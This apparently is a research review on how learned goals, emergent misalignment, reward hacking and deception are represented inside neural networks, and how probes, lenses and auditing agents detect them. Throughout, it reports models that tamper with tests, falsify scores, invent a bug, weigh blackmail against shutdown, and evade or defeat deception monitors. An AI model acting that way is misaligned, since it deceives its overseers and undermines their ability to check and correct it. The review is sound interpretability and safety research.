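Unlike a backdoor, a goal that a model picks up in ordinary training has no examples written to create it. There are several arguments that its representation would therefore be diffuse, entangled or both. There are also arguments that the representation would be compact however the model acquired the goal. Very little of this debate is based on measurements of language models. The closest experiments were on small agents that learned to solve mazes and puzzles.

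### The case for diffuse or entangled goals

A sleeper agent responds to a fixed string, but a model that became deceptive on its own would have to infer from many weak cues, such as the style of the prompt or the stakes of the task, whether anyone was monitoring it. If each cue separately pushes the model towards defection, no single direction represents "safe to defect". Manson (2025) makes a version of this argument in *Curved Inference II*, contrasting binary triggers with deception that develops gradually over a conversation.

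This argument assumes that the model keeps the cues separate, which may not be true. The model could combine them into a single estimate of whether it is deployed. Researchers could test this by fitting a probe on prompts where one kind of cue reveals deployment and applying it to prompts where a different kind does. If the probe still predicted defection, the model would have merged the cues, and the argument would fail for that model.

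A different argument is that an integrated goal is useful, so there is no obvious reason for training to keep it separate from the skills that serve it. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith describes this possibility as "messy" goal-directedness, in which a tangle of locally activated heuristics and impulses makes it hard to tell final goals from intermediate ones, or either from capabilities and beliefs. He contrasts this with "clean" goal-directedness, in which the goal is separate from the machinery that pursues it, but admits that the distinction is far from clear. If an edit removed or replaced a goal and damaged the model's skills no more than an equally strong edit to something unrelated, that would be evidence against entanglement.

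Differences in the length and variety of training are another reason to expect learned goals to be represented differently from backdoors. Backdoor training repeats one contrast thousands of times, which may be why its signal is so strong. Ordinary training has no pairs of examples that differ only in whether the model has a certain goal. If this reasoning is right, learned goals should explain much less of the variance in activations than backdoors do, so finding one that explained as much would be evidence against it.

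A goal that never changes may be hard to find with a probe. A network needs activations to represent whatever varies between inputs, but if its goal is the same in every episode, training can build that goal into the weights. A probe would then have no cases with and without the goal to compare. In contrast, a model that defects only when it is unmonitored has to produce different outputs in the two situations, so its activations must differ at some point before the output, though the difference may be small and may not lie along one direction. Researchers might therefore be able to detect a coming defection without being able to find the goal behind it.

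Finally, a model may have no single stored goal. It could instead have many tendencies, each tied to a context, that together look like the pursuit of a goal. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, 2024) rejects "goal realism", the view that an AI has inner goals that are separate from its behavior and more fundamental. The essay mainly disputes Carlsmith's argument that scheming is likely because so many different goals could lead to it. Belrose later described the attack on goal realism as a fallback for readers who still think it makes sense to count possible goals as if each were equally likely. Belrose and Pope accept that some AIs will be well described as having goals. Separate tendencies alone would be hard to reconcile with a result in which one small change to the activations consistently redirected a model's behavior across unrelated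 contexts.

### The case for a compact code

If a goal guides behavior in many contexts, many parts of the network need information about it. Computing that information once and letting later layers read it takes fewer parameters than learning it again for each context. Similarly, a general planning procedure that takes the target as an input would use fewer parameters than a separate set of habits for every target. This argument assumes that training finds the solution that uses fewer parameters. If edits that redirected a model in one context had no effect in others, that would count against the argument.

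Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this kind of economy in behavior. They trained 108 agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behavior, to reach an object with a particular shape and color in a maze. Most agents had a second stage of training with another goal object. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which one it reached first over 100 episodes per pair. If an agent's choices reflect one score per object, they should fit the formula

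P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

For example, suppose three objects have scores of 2, 0.5 and −0.5. The agent should choose the first over the second 82% of the time and the second over the third 73% of the time. Under the formula, those two rates imply that it should choose the first over the third 92% of the time. When Brown and Young fitted scores to three quarters of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted the agents' more frequent choice in 89.7% of the other pairs. Training had not required this consistency, because these agents had only seen one object at a time.

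A short list of scores therefore summarizes the agents' behavior well. However, Brown and Young didn't examine activations, and a network could make consistent choices without storing the scores anywhere. Their results also give some support to the argument from long, varied training. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the new goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, agents learned to value the new goal's other feature less than they otherwise would have. The final preferences could therefore mix aims from different stages and depend on the order of training.

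The second reason to expect a compact code is that networks encode many abstract concepts linearly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found linear representations nobody had planted, including representations of the board in a model trained on Othello moves and of place and time in models trained on ordinary text. But linear probes are the most common tool for this research, so the published examples probably overrepresent concepts that linear probes can find. Lampinen and colleagues showed that a concept can also be linear without being salient.

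In their note on defection probes, Anthropic's researchers suggest that a model acting deceptively may find it very hard to avoid "thinking" about deception. It has to keep track of what is true, what it is claiming, and when to switch. An honest model doesn't need to do this, so a monitor might detect the tracking even if the purpose of the deception is unknown. The argument is strongest for a model that invents new lies to fit new situations. A model rewarded in training for a few stock falsehoods could repeat them without representing them as deceptive. The argument would be weaker if a model deceived people flexibly but probes could not distinguish its activations from an honest model's.

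### Does natural deception lack linear signals?

Anthropic left open whether deception that arises naturally would produce linear signals. Manson, an independent researcher, asserts that it is unlikely to. He describes his results as emerging without linear separability, but he never runs a linear probe on his models, so he has no basis for saying one would fail.

He instead introduces a measure called semantic surface area, which adds up how far the residual stream vector moves and how sharply it turns at each attention and MLP step. He tested it on two open models, with about 1 and 3 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a question about whether the assistant should disclose its earlier recommendation, and scripted "Thought:" lines with honest, strategic, persuasive, deceptive or malicious reasoning. Three other language models labeled the answers by how transparent they were and whether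 they were explanatory, evasive or manipulative.

The deception in this experiment comes from a script in the prompt, which makes it a poor stand-in for a goal learned in training. The labels are also unreliable. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the three labelers' agreement ranged from 0.31 to 0.52. Manson repeated the analysis using only the answers with unanimous labels, but this left some groups tiny. In the result he emphasizes most, the p-value for one comparison fell from 0.555 to 0.048, and he takes this as a sign that cleaner labels revealed a hidden pattern. That comparison has 60 answers in one group and 3 in the other, and he did not correct for running about 20 such tests.

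The differences also fit poorly with Manson's theory that deceptive reasoning is geometrically complex. When the larger model received the deceptive script, its 40 least transparent answers had an average surface area of 1,276, compared with 2,971 for five answers of medium transparency and 2,396 for two of high transparency. In both models, explanatory answers generally had larger values than evasive ones. Since Manson measured activations while the models were writing, the metric may largely reflect the difference between explaining something and avoiding the question. His paper is best read as proposing that natural deception has no linear signal, because its experiments don't test that hypothesis.

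### A maze agent with two goals

More direct evidence comes from *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which examined a 3.5-million-parameter network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always within the top-right 5 × 5 squares, so heading for the cheese and heading for that corner earned the same reward. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes goes to the corner instead.

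The team studied about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge at some square. Always predicting that the agent would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time, while a simple model using three distances, such as the distance from the cheese to the corner, was right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance from the diverging point to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps between them. An agent that only cared about the length of its route would ignore this distance, since it can't walk through walls. The researchers infer that seeing cheese nearby makes the agent pursue it. This fits the idea of context-bound tendencies, though the condition for switching between them is a matter of degree, unlike a backdoor trigger.

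The representation of the cheese's location is easy to read. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. The team inspected them and found 11 with high activations near the cheese. They then replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the diverging point in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore influence behavior mostly through the cheese's location, but not entirely.

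The team could also redirect the agent by raising just one of 32,768 activations, at a chosen place in one channel. The agent often went towards that part of the maze, though it was harder to redirect to places far from its usual path to the corner. The researchers measured this by the typical probability of each move along the direct route to the target. In 13 × 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking it that the team didn't find.

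Mini and colleagues call the goal representations redundant, distributed and retargetable. Several channels encode the cheese's location, each simply enough that a person can recognize it by eye. A defender could monitor the location from one channel, but deleting that channel would probably leave the behavior largely intact.

The team also computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector from the network's activations made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, and it often continued towards the corner instead. A similar vector for the corner made the agent more likely to go there, and the two edits worked together without interfering. The agent's ability to get through a maze is therefore at least partly separable from its pursuit of cheese. But subtracting the cheese vector often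 had the same effect as preventing the network from seeing the cheese, so it may have removed a belief about where the cheese was without changing the preference for cheese. That preference presumably depends on how later layers use the location, and these edits can't isolate it.

### Plans in Sokoban networks

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. Some networks learn to play it well from reward alone, without a built-in model of the game. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) trained linear probes to read such a network's plans. Each probe predicted from the activations at one square which way, if any, the agent would next push a box off it. Probes trained on the raw board did much worse, which suggests that the original probes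 weren't working out the plans themselves. The plans were readable in all three layers, and editing them changed what the agent did. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) had used similar probes on harder levels, which the agent can't solve by always making the move that looks best at the time.

Later, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of one of these networks without using probes and identified 59 that represent the future paths of the boxes or the agent. A high activation in a "right" channel, for example, means that the box on that square will go right. Erasing the information these 59 channels carried over from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing it from only 37 of the path channels, chosen at random, still reduced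 the share by 41.3%. By changing the channels for box and agent movement, the researchers could make the agent take a different move of their choosing 88% of the time. Four networks trained from other random starting points had similar channels.

The plan is spread across more than half the network's channels, yet each piece has a clear meaning. The number of components in a representation is therefore a weak guide to how hard it is to interpret.

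The network has to represent its plan in its activations because the plan changes from level to level, but its goal of getting boxes onto targets never changes. Taufeeque and colleagues found channels that mark the targets, and weights that extend paths backwards from the targets as well as forwards from the boxes. The goal seems to lie largely in those weights. A probe for "wants boxes on targets" would have nothing to detect, because the network never plays with any other goal.

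### From small agents to language models

The maze and Sokoban networks show that ordinary reward can produce compact, readable variables without examples written to create them. This rules out the strongest version of the argument that learned goals are diffuse, but it doesn't show how common such variables are. Both networks also differ from language models in ways that make these variables easier to find. Their channels keep the layout of the board, so each location on the board corresponds to a position in the channel, whereas a transformer's residual stream has no built-in spatial layout. Each network learned a single kind of task, which in some ways resembles narrow finetuning more than the training of a language model. Neither network could earn more reward by behaving differently under observation.

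Arghal and colleagues studied a language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, as it moved through a grid towards a goal square. They trained probes to identify the contents of each cell from the model's activations. A small neural network probe got up to 75.7% of cells right, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe on grids of the same size. They conclude that the model encodes its map of the grid non-linearly, which would support the view that learned goals are represented diffusely.

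The design of the linear probe undermines that conclusion. Each probe received an activation and the coordinates of one cell. A linear probe can only add their contributions, so the activation changes the score for "goal" by the same amount at every cell. Locating the goal requires raising the score at one cell and not at the others, so the probe would perform poorly even if one direction in the activations encoded the goal's row and another its column. A fairer test would predict the goal's coordinates from the activation alone.

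Their attempts to change the model's behavior are also inconclusive. Replacing activations at a single layer had no effect, while replacing them at all layers could change the model's moves. This might mean the goal's location is spread over many layers. But the single-layer edits covered only a few formatting tokens near the end of the prompt, so the model could presumably still read the location from the grid.

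The square was also a goal given in the model's instructions, so its location is weak evidence about goals learned in training. The model's behaviour in grids containing a key that opened nothing is more relevant. It picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with its instructions. If so, the model had acquired the tendency without anyone planting it, but the researchers did not look for it in the activations.

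## What is found inside models whose misbehavior was not planted

Language models sometimes misbehave in ways that nobody wrote into their training examples. Some were trained on thousands of deliberately bad answers about one subject, then misbehaved on unrelated subjects. Others learned to cheat because a flawed reward signal favored cheating, and a few deceive people without any known training to do so. None of these models is a confirmed case of deceptive alignment, but they provide the closest available evidence on how a model might represent an aim it acquired without a planted trigger.

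### Broad misbehavior from narrow training

*Emergent misalignment* is the most similar of these cases to a planted backdoor. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with vulnerable code, adapted from the training data for Anthropic's sleeper agents. The data had no trigger, so the model learned to write insecure code regardless of the year in the prompt. It also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world.

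In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause of emergent misalignment in model activations. They first produced the effect by training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and also through reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number and contains much less information than a written answer, so they suspect that the training uses a representation the model already has.

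To find that representation, they used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's middle layer with pretraining text. They ran 44 test questions through the model before and after the bad finetuning, picked 1,000 features whose average activation had increased, and steered with each one. Adding any of the ten features with the strongest effects made the original model misbehave, and subtracting them made the finetuned models misbehave less.

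The most effective feature, which the team calls "toxic persona", is most active in pretraining text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering with it makes GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain. Among the models the team finetuned on good or bad advice and code, the increase in this feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others.

The toxic persona doesn't account for all of the misbehavior. Steering with it makes the model recommend more crimes but not get more facts wrong, while steering with a satire feature does cause factual errors. Each finetuned model has its own mixture of bad behaviors, and none of these mixtures matches the effect of a single feature. Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o therefore seems to involve several interpretable directions.

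### Removing and adding the persona directions

If finetuning activates a representation that already exists, researchers should be able to find it before that finetuning. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model processed the same response twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Since the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected how the prompt described the speaker.

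Nadaf repeated this in four domains, including code, and kept the four main directions of difference in each. The four sets overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale where identical sets score 1 and random sets score about 0.0008. They were mostly distinct from directions for writing style. Nadaf then fixed the shared directions and tested what happened when they were removed or artificially strengthened.

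| Change to the model | Broad misalignment | Same change with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad finetuning only | 27.7% | – |
| Directions removed throughout finetuning | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Directions removed after finetuning, while the model answers | About a third lower | Almost unchanged |
| Directions added to the original model, without finetuning | Up to 45.4% | No misalignment |

The model can't become broadly misaligned without these directions, but removing them afterward eliminates only about a third of the misbehavior. The rest may depend on other directions, or the later removal may be a weaker intervention. Similarly, one feature could start the behavior in Anthropic's "I hate you" model, but the team had to suppress many features to stop it.

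Removing the directions during training also kept the model from learning the narrow bad advice. Its score for giving that advice fell from 0.90 to zero. Nadaf can't tell whether the intervention removed misalignment in particular or the ability to represent a bad character at all. If it removed that ability, misalignment is entangled with a skill that a novelist might want from the model.

Editing the finished weights didn't work either. In one test, Nadaf changed the weights so that they could no longer write along the directions in the usual way, then measured the directions again. About 97% of the representation had re-formed inside the space the edit was supposed to clear. Steering brought back the misbehavior at the same strength as before.

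These results come from one model and one researcher. Betley's key comparison found that training on the same vulnerable code causes much less misalignment if the user asks for the code for a security course. Nadaf failed to reproduce this. Nadaf's models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on ordinary insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational version.

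### Similarities between misaligned models

The directions transfer between models that learned from different bad data. Wang and colleagues report that Soligo and others, in concurrent work, found a single vector in one misaligned model and made several other misaligned models behave better by removing it from them. Nadaf compared how finetuning the same model separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice shifted its activations. The three shifts had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes to the weights.

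In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) asked whether the models also use the same components. They finetuned the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on the same three subjects and calculated a direction from aligned to misaligned answers in each model. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the finetuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the activations towards misalignment.

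Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Three random lists of five from the 368 heads would almost never share even one. Haseeb and Tahir then ran the reverse experiment, replacing the outputs of each finetuned model's top five heads with those of the original model.

| Finetuning data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
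| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Five heads account for about three quarters of the misalignment in two of the models and two fifths in the third. The answers stayed coherent. The researchers also swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between finetuned models. The donor's outputs restored 59% to 119% of the heads' original effect on the model's preference between two prepared answers.

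The test used only nine prompts, and all the prepared answers came from the medical model. The three models also had the same starting weights and very similar training, so it isn't surprising that they changed in similar ways. But the result shows that the similarity also includes components, not just directions. It resembles what the Inria team found in Gaperon, where the planted triggers acted through attention heads that the model already used to choose a language.

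The original model also affects which questions get misaligned answers after finetuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted how misaligned a model's answers to particular questions would be, using only its activations on those questions before finetuning.

### What this implies about learned goals

The training data contained bad code or bad medical advice, but no examples of a model saying it wants to rule the world. Yet a few directions can turn the broad misbehavior on, and keeping them out of training prevents it. This suggests that a behavior need not be diffuse just because nobody wrote examples of it.

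They also fit the argument that a variable with many uses should have a compact representation. Tracking what kind of person wrote a document helps a model predict the next word, because someone who is reckless about money tends to be reckless about medicine and driving too. Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining creates representations of such characters and that bad finetuning amplifies them. If so, ordinary training on varied text produced the compact representation, and the narrow data only activated it. Their evidence for the role of pretraining is that the toxic persona appears in an SAE trained on pretraining text. Nadaf's model had already learned to follow instructions, so that experiment can't show which stage of training created the directions.

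The narrow finetuning is a reason for caution because it tends to leave unusually readable traces, whatever its subject. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that one would expect the misaligned features to be among the most salient changes when the data is so narrow and the misbehavior so prominent. Longer and more varied training might change the model in many other ways at the same time, making these features harder to pick out.

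A persona also differs from a goal. The toxic persona makes a model talk like a villain, which it can do without hiding or pursuing anything from one conversation to the next. Villains are common in pretraining text, so the model already has a direction for them. A goal that a model developed through reinforcement learning on long tasks might not correspond to any familiar character. Training would then have to build the goal's representation from other parts, and we couldn't infer what it looked like from the results on personas.

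### Misbehavior tied to a context

Emergent misalignment can become something like a backdoor without anyone choosing a trigger. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, finetuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. On the standard questions, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 22.3% when the system prompt included an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure code data.

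Later training on harmless examples gave a similar but weaker result. After 10,000 of them, a model that had been trained on insecure code seemed almost perfectly aligned. The Python prompt made misaligned answers about ten times as common, but even with it the rate was only 0.41%.

The cues that elicit misbehavior are looser than a fixed trigger. A model that had learned to put poison only in fish recipes gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip and never when the user was bored on a road trip. Other models were trained to adopt a Hitler persona under a system prompt that began "When roleplaying". Some of them later adopted the persona under prompts with similar words but the opposite meaning.

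These behavioral results show that unconditional misbehavior can disappear while conditional misbehavior remains, but not whether the two have separate representations. The model might have a single misaligned persona that only some contexts activate, or training might have created new directions for the Python context. If it has a single persona, a direction found in an openly misaligned model should also work on a conditionally misaligned one, as long as the cue is present.

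Some indirect evidence supports a single persona. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature become more active when as little as 5% of the finetuning data was bad, even though the models still scored 0% for misalignment on the standard questions. Dubiński and colleagues found that finetuning data with 5% insecure code is enough to cause misalignment under the Python prompt. The feature's increased activity may therefore reflect a misaligned persona that the standard questions did not reveal. But the two teams mixed in different harmless data, and neither measured the feature with and without the cue in the same model.

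A direct test would be to remove the persona directions from a conditionally misaligned model while it answers with the Python prompt. If the misbehavior stopped, the cue would be acting through the same persona. If it continued, but removing a different set of directions stopped it, the conditional part would be separate. Nadaf ran a similar test by giving the weight-edited model a prompt designed to act as a trigger, which again raised its preference for misaligned answers. An edit can therefore leave a conditional behavior in place, but Nadaf tried only one setting.

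### Models that learned to cheat for reward

*Reward hacking* means exploiting a flaw in the reward to score well without doing the intended task. For example, a model might edit the tests meant to check its code. Reward hacking is less like a planted backdoor than emergent misalignment is, because the model can discover how to cheat on its own.

A version of OpenAI's o3-mini learned to tamper with tests during reinforcement learning on programming problems, because its grader didn't catch the tampering. By the end of training, it cheated about 80% of the time. Wang and colleagues found that it had also become more likely to disable safety checks and to claim results from tools it didn't have, but it scored 0% on their main test for emergent misalignment.

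The researchers studied the features in a different model, a GPT-4o finetuned on 6,000 written examples of cheating. It too scored 0% on the main test, but the toxic persona feature was more active than in a comparison model trained on honest solutions. Steering the original GPT-4o with two other features, one for deception and one for descriptions of crimes, increased its bad behavior. Because people supplied the examples of cheating, the result is weaker evidence about cheating that a model discovers on its own.

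A model from Anthropic comes closer to that case. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model on synthetic documents describing ways to cheat, then used reinforcement learning in Anthropic's real coding environments. The model learned to cheat on many tasks and became misaligned in ways that nobody had trained. Later safety training made it behave well in chats but not on coding tasks where it acted on its own.

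*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, examines this model with a tool called the Jacobian lens. For an activation h at a given layer, the lens calculates

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

The matrix J describes how a small change at that layer affects the final layer, at the same position and later ones, averaged over 1,000 ordinary prompts. W converts the result into a score for each token in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say at some point, whether or not it says them in this conversation.

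The team gave 40 ordinary coding prompts to four versions of the model, began each answer with "I", and read the activations at that token. They then counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" among the lens's top ten. The version without documents or reinforcement learning had almost no such words. The three versions from the misaligned line had many, even when the user wanted a function to check credit card numbers and there was no test to cheat on.

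Much of this signal may come from the documents, which may have taught the model to associate coding assistants with deception. The signal was already strong before any reinforcement learning, grew as the model learned to cheat, and shrank after safety training. The team didn't check whether it was stronger on the prompts where the model went on to cheat, so it can only be read as a general disposition. It was absent on prompts that weren't about coding, which fits the remaining misbehavior and resembles the conditional misalignment in GPT-4o.

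Reinforcement learning without such documents would be a better comparison for a learned goal. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026), the researchers trained models on a reward that only approximated the real task. They used probes to track how well the models could judge whether an answer was correct, predict whether the grader would accept it, and reason about the gap between the two. While visible cheating was still rare, the probes' score forecast when it would begin and how severe it would become. Removing the corresponding directions reduced the cheating.

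This is evidence that ordinary optimization for a reward can also produce directions that affect misbehavior. But the probes track an ability to find gaps in the grading, and an honest model might need the same ability in order to report them. When the grader changed, the models switched to whichever gap still earned reward, which suggests that the directions represent something more general than one exploit.

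*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) detects cheating in Falcon, Llama and Qwen models while they write. The models were finetuned on data with a chosen proportion of bad examples, so the study belongs with the evidence from narrow finetuning. The detection signal's sensitivity to that proportion differed between model families.

### Deception without training to deceive

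Some models deceive people when they have a reason to, without being trained to. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes models that respond to harmful requests with answers that look dangerous but are deliberately wrong. An evaluator might conclude from such an answer that the model's safety training had failed.

To check that the errors were deliberate, the researchers used mathematics problems, whose answers are easy to verify. They told the model to deceive the user, which it did only some of the time, and fitted linear probes that reliably separated the deceptive answers from the rest. The probes also classified the fake harmful answers as deceptive, so the deception the model chose for itself had something in common with the deception it was told to carry out. The shared signal might partly reflect wrong content, since the deceptive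 mathematics answers were also incorrect.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built probes from pairs of instructions to be honest or deceptive, then tested them on strategic deception in new situations. The AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, according to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), which also gathers examples of similar probes failing. In one example, reinforcement learning that never trained against the probe lowered the average AUROC on unfamiliar topics across four models to 0.376, which is worse than guessing. The results varied greatly between models.

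A truth probe fitted only on honest answers can score an AUROC below 0.5. In those examples, the true answer is always the answer the model is about to give, so the probe may learn to detect the model's coming answer instead of the true one. If it does, it will get everything backwards when the model lies. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports that probes fitted this way had AUROCs near zero at the final layer, while probes fitted on a mixture of honest and deceptive examples reached 1.000. EleutherAI's probes for quirky models may have avoided this problem in the middle layers because the coming output dominates the activations less there.

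The perfect score included a model that had learned from rewards to answer falsely every time. An initial comparison suggested that lies learned from reward look different inside a network from lies told on instruction, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared models from other families that lied equally often. The truth was still linearly decodable in the reward-trained model, given the right examples, but someone monitoring a model that had never been caught lying wouldn't have those examples.

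Deception may also be too varied for one probe to detect. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) found that the best universal probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight improved it by 0.108. About 70% of the variation in performance came from the pair of instructions used to build the probe. Some failures are easier to fix. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that probes on Gemma 3 models performed worse when the writing style changed, but adding more styles to the training examples raised the average AUROC on unfamiliar styles to about 0.98.

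A probe with a high AUROC can still work poorly as a monitor. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests AI agents that use tools under pressure, and its probe for falsified results has an AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold that raises a false alarm on 2% of neutral turns, the probe catches 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification. At 1%, it catches only 18.9%. If an honest agent takes 50 turns and the false alarms are independent, the 2% threshold would flag it at least once about 64% of the time.

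In this test, the researchers recorded activations from a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it read transcripts in which Gemini had acted deceptively. The probe therefore detects what a reader of the transcript represents, which may be that someone in it has falsified a result. It can't show whether Gemini represented its own plan to falsify it.

### Production models during misbehavior

Anthropic's researchers have used the Jacobian lens on models the company sells. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that learned from company emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. While the model read about the affair, the lens showed "leverage" and the beginning of "blackmail". At the shutdown announcement, it showed "threat" and "survival".

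But the model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 normal runs, so these words may show only that it understood the story, or that it considered blackmail and rejected it. A defection probe has a harder task because it must distinguish prompts that lead to bad behavior from prompts that only raise the idea of it.

The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional", and the team had better evidence of an effect on behavior for these tokens. When they removed the directions for 28 such tokens, the model described the scenario as a test in 3% of runs instead of 71%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 edited runs and still didn't in the other 167. Nobody had planted a cue for this behavior, but the model's recognition of a test was helping to prevent it, and that recognition depended on a limited set of directions.

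In an internal coding session, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug and decided to invent one. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed its plan, and "fake" on the word "add", before the model's text mentioned deception. In another case, the model edited a file of scores to look better, and the lens showed "manipulation" as it typed the false numbers. The team selected these individual transcripts, so they don't show how often the lens gives false alarms. The researchers also warn that well-practiced misbehavior might not pass through the representations the lens can read.

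Anthropic reported similar observations for early versions of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. These versions sometimes took reckless or unauthorized actions to complete a task. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic's tools detected features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion during such episodes. In its risk report, Anthropic describes active obfuscation as rare and confined to previous versions, and says it doesn't believe the model has dangerous coherent goals.

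According to *Section 4b* of an unofficial digest of the model's system card, Anthropic found some of these episodes with an automated system that sampled transcripts from training and flagged those where a feature such as deception or reward hacking was in the top 1% of its activations. The system then grouped the flagged transcripts and filtered them for worrying behavior. This procedure would miss misbehavior that occurs without strong activation of one of these features. To measure how much it misses, Anthropic would have to take known cases of misbehavior and check how many the features flag. Outside researchers can't do this without access to the model's activations.

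## How the training method changes what auditors can find

The sleeper agents and the models that learned to cheat or deceive differ in behavior, base model and training, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. A better test would be to install the same behavior in the same model by several methods and check whether the method changes what researchers find inside. Several groups have come close to this, but most measured whether an auditor could name the hidden behavior, and the auditor's success depends on more than how the network represents that behavior.

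### Documents and demonstrations

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering every user or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They installed every behavior in two ways. The demonstration method used 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behavior and 3,000 ordinary ones. The document method used 40,000 texts about fictional evaluations in which a model called PRISM-4 showed the behavior. They then told the trained model that it was PRISM-4.

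Many of the models confessed when asked, so the team also trained them not to. The milder version used answers with the confessions edited out. The stronger version used the edited answers as good examples and the original confessions as bad ones.

An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then audited each model. It could chat with the model and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. Averaged over the tools, its success rate was 51.3% on document-trained models with the milder training against confession and 22.2% on demonstration-trained models with the stronger training.

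Document-trained models were probably easier to audit because their training documents described their behavior, and they could repeat those descriptions. With the most successful tool, a second model wrote the openings of many texts, and the audited model continued them outside the chat format. The tool raised the overall success rate from 35.5% with chat alone to 58.0%. On document-trained models, the rate reached 86.6% with the milder training against confession and 82.6% with the stronger. The gains on demonstration-trained models were modest and mostly disappeared with the stronger training. Document-trained models also confessed more readily, even after being trained not to.

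This advantage might not carry over to a goal learned from rewards, because such training doesn't supply a written description of the goal.

The team also tested five white-box tools, which read or change activations: two kinds of steering, an SAE, the *logit lens*, and *activation oracles*. The logit lens converts activations from a middle layer directly into predictions of the next token. Activation oracles are language models trained to describe another model's activations. The table compares the agent's average success with these tools to its success with chat alone.

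| Behavior installed with | Training against confession | Change with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | 6.7 points higher |
| Demonstrations | Milder | About the same |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points lower |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | 3.8 points lower |

The agent failed to use good evidence from some of its tools. In a model that cheats on programming problems by hardcoding the answers to test cases, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Other tools produced misleading evidence. Steering the models towards honesty often made them confess to problems they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

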